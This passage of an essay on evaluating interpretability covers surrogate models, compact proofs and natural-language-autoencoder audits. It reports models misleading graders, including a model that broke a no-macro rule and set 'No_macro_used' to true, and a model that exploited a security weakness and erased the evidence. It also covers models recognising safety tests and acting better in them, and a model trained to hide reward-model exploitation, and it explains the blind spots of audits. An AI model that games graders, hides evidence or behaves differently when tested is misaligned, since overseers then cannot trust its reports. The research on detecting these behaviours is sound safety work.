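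The surrogate's 67% is surprisingly low. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, the 11-point gap between them would equal the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. That would be nearly all of the network's 13-point error. Some of the gap may instead come from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or divided the data. The main point holds either way, because no linear surrogate could have scored above 78% on data where the best linear fit scores 78%.

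In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices in the middle 80% of neighbourhoods by income. The surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions, both in those neighbourhoods and in the richest 10%. Its price predictions were less accurate than the network's in the middle group but more accurate among the richest, because the network's predictions had become much worse there. As with one-hot attention, judging the network by the simpler model's success would be misleading.

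A surrogate meant to describe the network should reproduce the network's mistakes, so poor performance on the task is not in itself a flaw. But a person who wants to know why the network beats simpler models should check how much of that advantage the surrogate retains.

### Compact proofs

Substitution tests cover only a sample of inputs, so they can't rule out failures on the rest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretations to prove guarantees that cover every possible input. Each proof gives a lower bound $b$ on the network's average accuracy $\bar s$. A better explanation should make the proof shorter or the bound closer to the true accuracy.

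Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP. The head attended more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copied what it attended to into the output.

Running the network on all $64^4$ (nearly 17 million) inputs proves its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that being correct on some inputs guarantees being correct on others. For example, the network must be correct on the input 5, 9, 2, 7 if it is correct on every input that ends in 7, has 9 as its largest number, and contains at most one other value, either 5 or 2.

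The shortest proofs rely on the full explanation. They treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and replace the table of attention scores with an approximation in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. They assume that anything the explanation doesn't cover takes its most harmful value. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
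|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate both attention and the direct path to the output | 2 million | 28.3% |

All four rows describe the same networks, whose average accuracy is 99.9%. Looser explanations allow much shorter proofs, but the minimum accuracy they guarantee is lower. The 28.3% guarantee is low because the explanation is too rough to show that the network is usually right.

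The bound depends on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. Among proofs of similar length that used the simple approximation to attention, the bound tended to be higher for networks that the approximation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length to measure its simplicity. These measures can also be used to choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing accounts of the same networks into proofs, and its own account gave better bounds with less computation.

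The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 independent errors, each equal to 1 or −1. They mostly cancel, so the size of their total is typically about 10, but a proof that doesn't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they separately approximated each of the matrices used to compute the attention scores. The true error was small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

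The problem becomes worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, the proof uses

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can enlarge a difference, and $\delta_\ell$ is the new error that arises there. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. Without the doubling it would be 0.12.

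For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single MLP but not for the whole network. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the neuron's response to them together isn't the sum of its responses to each. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps helped. With this training, keeping only the most influential feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's benefit, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

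### Average and worst-case error

Gross and colleagues assume the worst about the unexplained parts of the network, but their result is still an average over inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% allows the network to fail on the remaining 4.7%, which could include every input that someone cares about. Substitution tests usually average over both the unexplained parts and the inputs. A replacement model that agrees with the original on 999 of 1,000 prompts is useless for studying a hidden behaviour if the one exception is the prompt that triggers it.

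Even a formal guarantee about average loss can be easy to obtain. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used a language model's SAE to derive an upper bound on the model's average loss. For a fixed set of SAE features, the bound is the sum of the loss with the SAE in place, the change that the SAE causes, and an allowance for features missing from the set and for sampling error. They count the SAE as preserving enough information if the bound is lower than the loss from uniform guessing. The SAE at layer 20 of Llama 3 8B met this criterion with enough data, although inserting it changed the model's most probable token nearly two thirds of the time.

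Reporting the spread of errors takes almost no extra work. EleutherAI gave the median and the middle half of its KL divergences because a few badly predicted prompts would have dominated the mean. For a summary that has to support a safety decision, the worst few percent of prompts and the results for each important group of inputs are more informative than either figure. Dividing inputs by how well a hypothesis fits them, as described earlier, is one way to find those groups. A sample can't establish the true worst case, and proofs that could are so far limited to very small networks. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could compromise by replacing worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts with estimates of how such errors typically combine.

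## Using summaries to predict and diagnose behaviour

A summary too rough to run a network on may still help a person predict what the network will do or find out why it did something strange. It helps with prediction if people forecast the network's behaviour better with it than without it, and with diagnosis if it leads them to a cause they can confirm in another way.

A summary can match a component well without being useful for predicting or diagnosing the model's behaviour. If the label "legal text" fits a neuron in a customer-service model well, a manager can infer that the neuron will probably be active on a contract, but not that the model will refuse to discuss the contract.

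### The prediction test

The test needs an observer, who can be a person or another model:

1. Show the observer how the network behaved on one input.
2. Ask the observer to predict what the network will do on a related input.
3. Ask again, this time with the summary.
4. Compare both predictions with what the network actually does.

Suppose an observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without the summary. With it, the observer corrects 15 of the 30 mistakes but gets six of the previously correct predictions wrong, for a total of 79 and a gain of nine percentage points. Step 2 matters because some networks are easy to predict. If a network answers "no" to nearly everything, an observer can predict its answers well even with a useless summary.

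Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

In the example it is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A value of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the summary, 0 means the summary doesn't help, and a negative value means the summary makes the predictions worse.

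They applied the test to the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers. These explanations are ordinary replies to a user, so the results don't directly show how useful component labels or descriptions of activations are. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease. Five models served as observers. Each saw a question, the answer the explaining model gave, and a second question from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. There were 7,000 such pairs of questions.

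Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The average NSG varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that observers reached using its explanations.

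A plausible explanation might help even if it reveals nothing about the model that wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations produced a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have access to some information about themselves that other models lack. However, the substitutes kept between 88% and 95% of the gain, so another model could supply most of what made the explanations useful from the question and answer.

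The average also does not show how often explanations mislead observers. For about 15% of pairs with the smallest Qwen model, and 6% to 8% with the strongest models, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

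Barez and colleagues recommend further checks on models' reports about themselves. If a model claims to have used a certain fact, replacing that fact inside the network should change the answer. Rewording the question should not change the explanation, and the model should be more confident in its accurate explanations than in its inaccurate ones.

Summaries of activations have done worse at prediction so far. In the test of ordinary conversations described earlier, activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and labelled SAE features did not improve on predictions from the transcript alone. The transcript is a harder baseline to beat because it often contains reasons as well as an answer. An investigator who has the transcript should use that baseline too, since a summary is only worth producing if it adds to what the transcript shows.

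### Two diagnoses from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Diagnosis starts with observed behaviour. Early pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to describe the model's activations as it processed such prompts. In one case the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian, even at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

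They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began to write in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that tended to make up mentions of foreign languages would not have produced this pattern.

The model seemed to be guessing the user's "real" native language from very weak evidence. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that somebody had forgotten to translate. They searched the training data and found such examples. The search could easily have found nothing, so this result gives their explanation some support, but retraining the model without the examples would test more directly whether they caused the problem.

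In another case, a user told the model to calculate a sum with a tool. The experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read these mentions as a sign that the model had detected the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

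They checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly SAE features influence a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, before it had the tool's result. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both the tool's result and its own, but more strongly on its own. The graph supports the explanation that the model had computed an answer in advance, though an estimate of influence is weaker evidence than changing the feature and seeing the answer change.

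In both cases, researchers took a hypothesis from the descriptions and used other evidence to decide whether to accept it. Šekrst and Geld compare this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Where an idea came from doesn't matter if there is a separate test of whether it is true. NLAs can therefore be useful despite their many false claims, because a false claim only wastes the time needed to check it, as long as somebody does check.

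The check also has to be able to fail when the description is wrong. Searching the training data is a good check because it doesn't involve the NLA. Running the same NLA on the next token is a much weaker check, since both descriptions may share a mistake.

Some findings have no comparable check. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The rule-breaking is visible in the code, but the motive is not; according to the NLA's descriptions, the model was trying to mislead whoever graded the task. Bazzani and Mossing mention a similar case in which an early version of the model exploited a security weakness and then removed the evidence, which the descriptions presented as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor should report the actions as established and the motives as hypotheses.

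Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to verify descriptions independently is easiest to follow where it is least needed. Developers can check a claim about a language switch, but they have no training document or transcript that would settle whether a model has a secret belief. Measuring evaluation awareness shows how much indirect checks can establish.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

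A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also recognise one without saying so. For example, in a scenario that gave Claude Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but an NLA's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

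To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had an NLA describe the activation at each. A grading model checked the descriptions for references to a test or benchmark, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one description contained such a reference. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

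Nobody can observe whether the model really believes that it is in a test. The researchers therefore changed three things that should affect such a belief:

| Comparison | Expected effect on the measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against real use | Higher in tests | Above 5% in 10 of 16 tests; 4% for Claude Code sessions |
| Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | Up or down | As expected in all six tests |
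| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Lower or equal in all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise |

The Claude Code figure, two of 50 sessions, is a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. In both sessions, the user was designing evaluations. In seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for a general audience, gives the rate as 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding. It was under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

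These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they are not the model's own estimate of the probability that it is being tested. They also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If the grading model wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts when checking 50 descriptions from each. Sampling can also miss real awareness. If a 3,000-token response contains a single 20-token remark about being tested, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 72% of the time.

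This may partly explain an odd result in the blackmail scenario, where the model openly mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected awareness of testing. However, the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't indicate this awareness either, so the NLA itself must have missed something.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out two problems with the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test. The question could prompt the model to reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had overlooked, and a deceptive model might lie. They accept that a linear probe could avoid both problems.

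The comparisons provide good evidence that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three changes in the same way. Some published examples make this a serious possibility. One description counted as showing awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which a model could represent without expecting anybody to evaluate it.

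Prompts that have the format of a test but come from real use would be more informative. For example, a student revising for an exam might paste in a benchmark question for help. A high score on such prompts would suggest that the measure detects the format.

### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often an audit finds a problem by building the problem into a model themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly give those recipes higher scores.

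The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model biases, not just list the model's odd habits.

Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the response and applied the NLA to that response. Some of the descriptions included the phrase "known reward model biases".

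The SAE helped auditors find individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that didn't include the invented study. But the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the misaligned model, which gave it indirect access to what that model had learned.

Simpler methods can work better when the training data are available. Auditors who could search only the text from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately, and an NLA didn't help them. When they could search all the training data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause. They did worse in this case, but the NLA improved their results.

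The success rate also depended on the choice of layer, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model couldn't make as well. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Summaries from NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Even with the right layer, at least 85% of audits without training data failed.

If the original version of a model is available, an auditor can compare it with the current one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models trained to conceal a secret word. It applied NLAs to the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it came from, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Comparing versions should help most when the problem arose during a known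 stage of training.

### What positive and negative findings are worth

A tool that misses 85% of problems can still be valuable, because a flag can be more informative than the absence of one. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 2,000 models have a hidden motive, and an audit flags 15% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Both rates are plausible. The benchmark had a similar success rate, and Bazzani and Mossing found a false-alarm rate of about 1% when they used NLAs to detect made-up results in a model's work, although that is a different task.

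| | Hidden motive | No hidden motive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Not flagged | 85 | 1,881 | 1,966 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged model has a hidden motive:

$$P(\text{motive}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.15\times 0.05}{0.15\times 0.05 + 0.01\times 0.95} = \frac{15}{34} = 0.44.$$

A flag raises the probability that a model has a hidden motive from 5% to 44%. More than half of the flags are still false, so a flag alone doesn't justify announcing a hidden motive. But investigating the 34 flagged models is much easier than investigating all 2,000. If an independent check confirms 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, about 13 models remain, of which 12 have a hidden motive, and the probability rises to 93%.

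If the audit doesn't flag a model, the probability that the model has a hidden motive falls only from 5% to 4.3% (85/1,966), because the audit misses most hidden motives and so usually finds nothing whether or not one is present. To lower this probability to 0.5% with the same false-alarm rate, an audit would have to catch about 91% of hidden motives.

Repeating the audit helps only if a later audit can catch a hidden motive that an earlier one missed. Ten independent audits without a flag would lower the probability of a hidden motive to 1.1%. But suppose half of all hidden motives never show up in the descriptions, so audits flag those models no more often than models without one, while each audit catches 29% of the rest. The average detection rate is still 15%, but ten clean audits now lower the probability only to 2.7%, and further audits could never bring it below 2.6%.

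Such blind spots are plausible. The NLA for a later layer missed the model's general motive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as what triggers a hidden behaviour. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will clear the model if no description looks suspicious.

The value of a positive finding depends on the audit's false-alarm rate and on how common hidden motives are. Suppose an audit flags 15% of models with a hidden motive and 1% of models without one. If only one model in 1,000 had a hidden motive, a flag would raise the probability to just 1.5%. If the false-alarm rate were also 15%, a flag would be uninformative, because the audit would flag both kinds of model equally often. Auditors therefore need more than a success rate on one deliberately misaligned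 model. They should also run the same procedure on models without a hidden motive to measure the false-alarm rate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using Bayes' rule for explanations too. For two explanations $e_1$ and $e_2$ and a set of results $T$,

$$\frac{P(e_1\mid T)}{P(e_2\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid e_1)}{P(T\mid e_2)}\times\frac{P(e_1)}{P(e_2)}.$$

Suppose $e_1$ is that Claude believes it is in a test and $e_2$ is that it recognises an artificial prompt. Both may predict the results of all three comparisons equally well. If they do, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the two explanations are as hard to tell apart as lung opacity and the corner mark on the X-rays. The two explanations would make different predictions for the student's exam question.

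### Is usefulness enough?

Pragmatists judge interpretations by such practical results, while realists judge them by whether they identify the mechanism the network implements. The realist aim is closely related to what many researchers call ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand a network completely.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse engineering. Its strongest argument is that researchers easily fool themselves without a task that gives them feedback. In 2024 the team spent much of its time improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but better scores didn't show what the SAEs were good for. The team learned more by testing them on tasks. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, it found that probes on SAE features mostly didn't generalise better to new kinds of input,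 but SAEs were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

The team also points to an audit in which partial understanding was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognises a test, but they had to rule out that the subtraction had caused the bad behaviour as a side effect, which Google DeepMind describes as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

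A realist can reply that success on a task may not last. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares pragmatic fixes to changing a program's settings until it happens to work. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and future AI systems may be very different from current ones. Gao also argues that a full account of the mechanism would let researchers distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same behaviour, for example about whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Similarly, a programmer who switches from printing a few values to using a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

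Google DeepMind accepts part of this criticism. A lie detector that reacts only to a thought like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every subtle lie. It proposes to keep looking for cases where doing well on the task wouldn't achieve the real goal. Pragmatists can also test understanding directly, for example by predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from resisting shutdown.

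Pragmatists mainly object that complete understanding may be impossible. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that a network contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out relevant structure everywhere else in the network. Networks also compensate for damage to their parts, which makes interventions hard to interpret. The commenter adds that if realists settle for answers that are only more reliable than before, it's unclear how their programme differs from the pragmatic one.

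Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible but thinks that researchers can measure progress towards it. EleutherAI tried one such measure, replacing a model's real activations with ones predicted from text labels. All existing methods score zero on the strongest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones, on which they have made progress. In 2022, an explanation of how a model completes one simple kind of sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads. By 2025, researchers could explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. However, they did this by training new models to be easier to understand, and it isn't certain that the method will extend to existing ones.

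The pragmatic standard seems sufficient for diagnosing behaviour that somebody has already noticed. The malformed training data would have been worth finding even if every description that led to them had been partly wrong. The realists have a stronger case when an audit is looking for a dangerous motive that nobody has seen. Finding no such motive is evidence that the model lacks one only to the extent that the method would have detected it, and a list of successful diagnoses can't establish that it would have.
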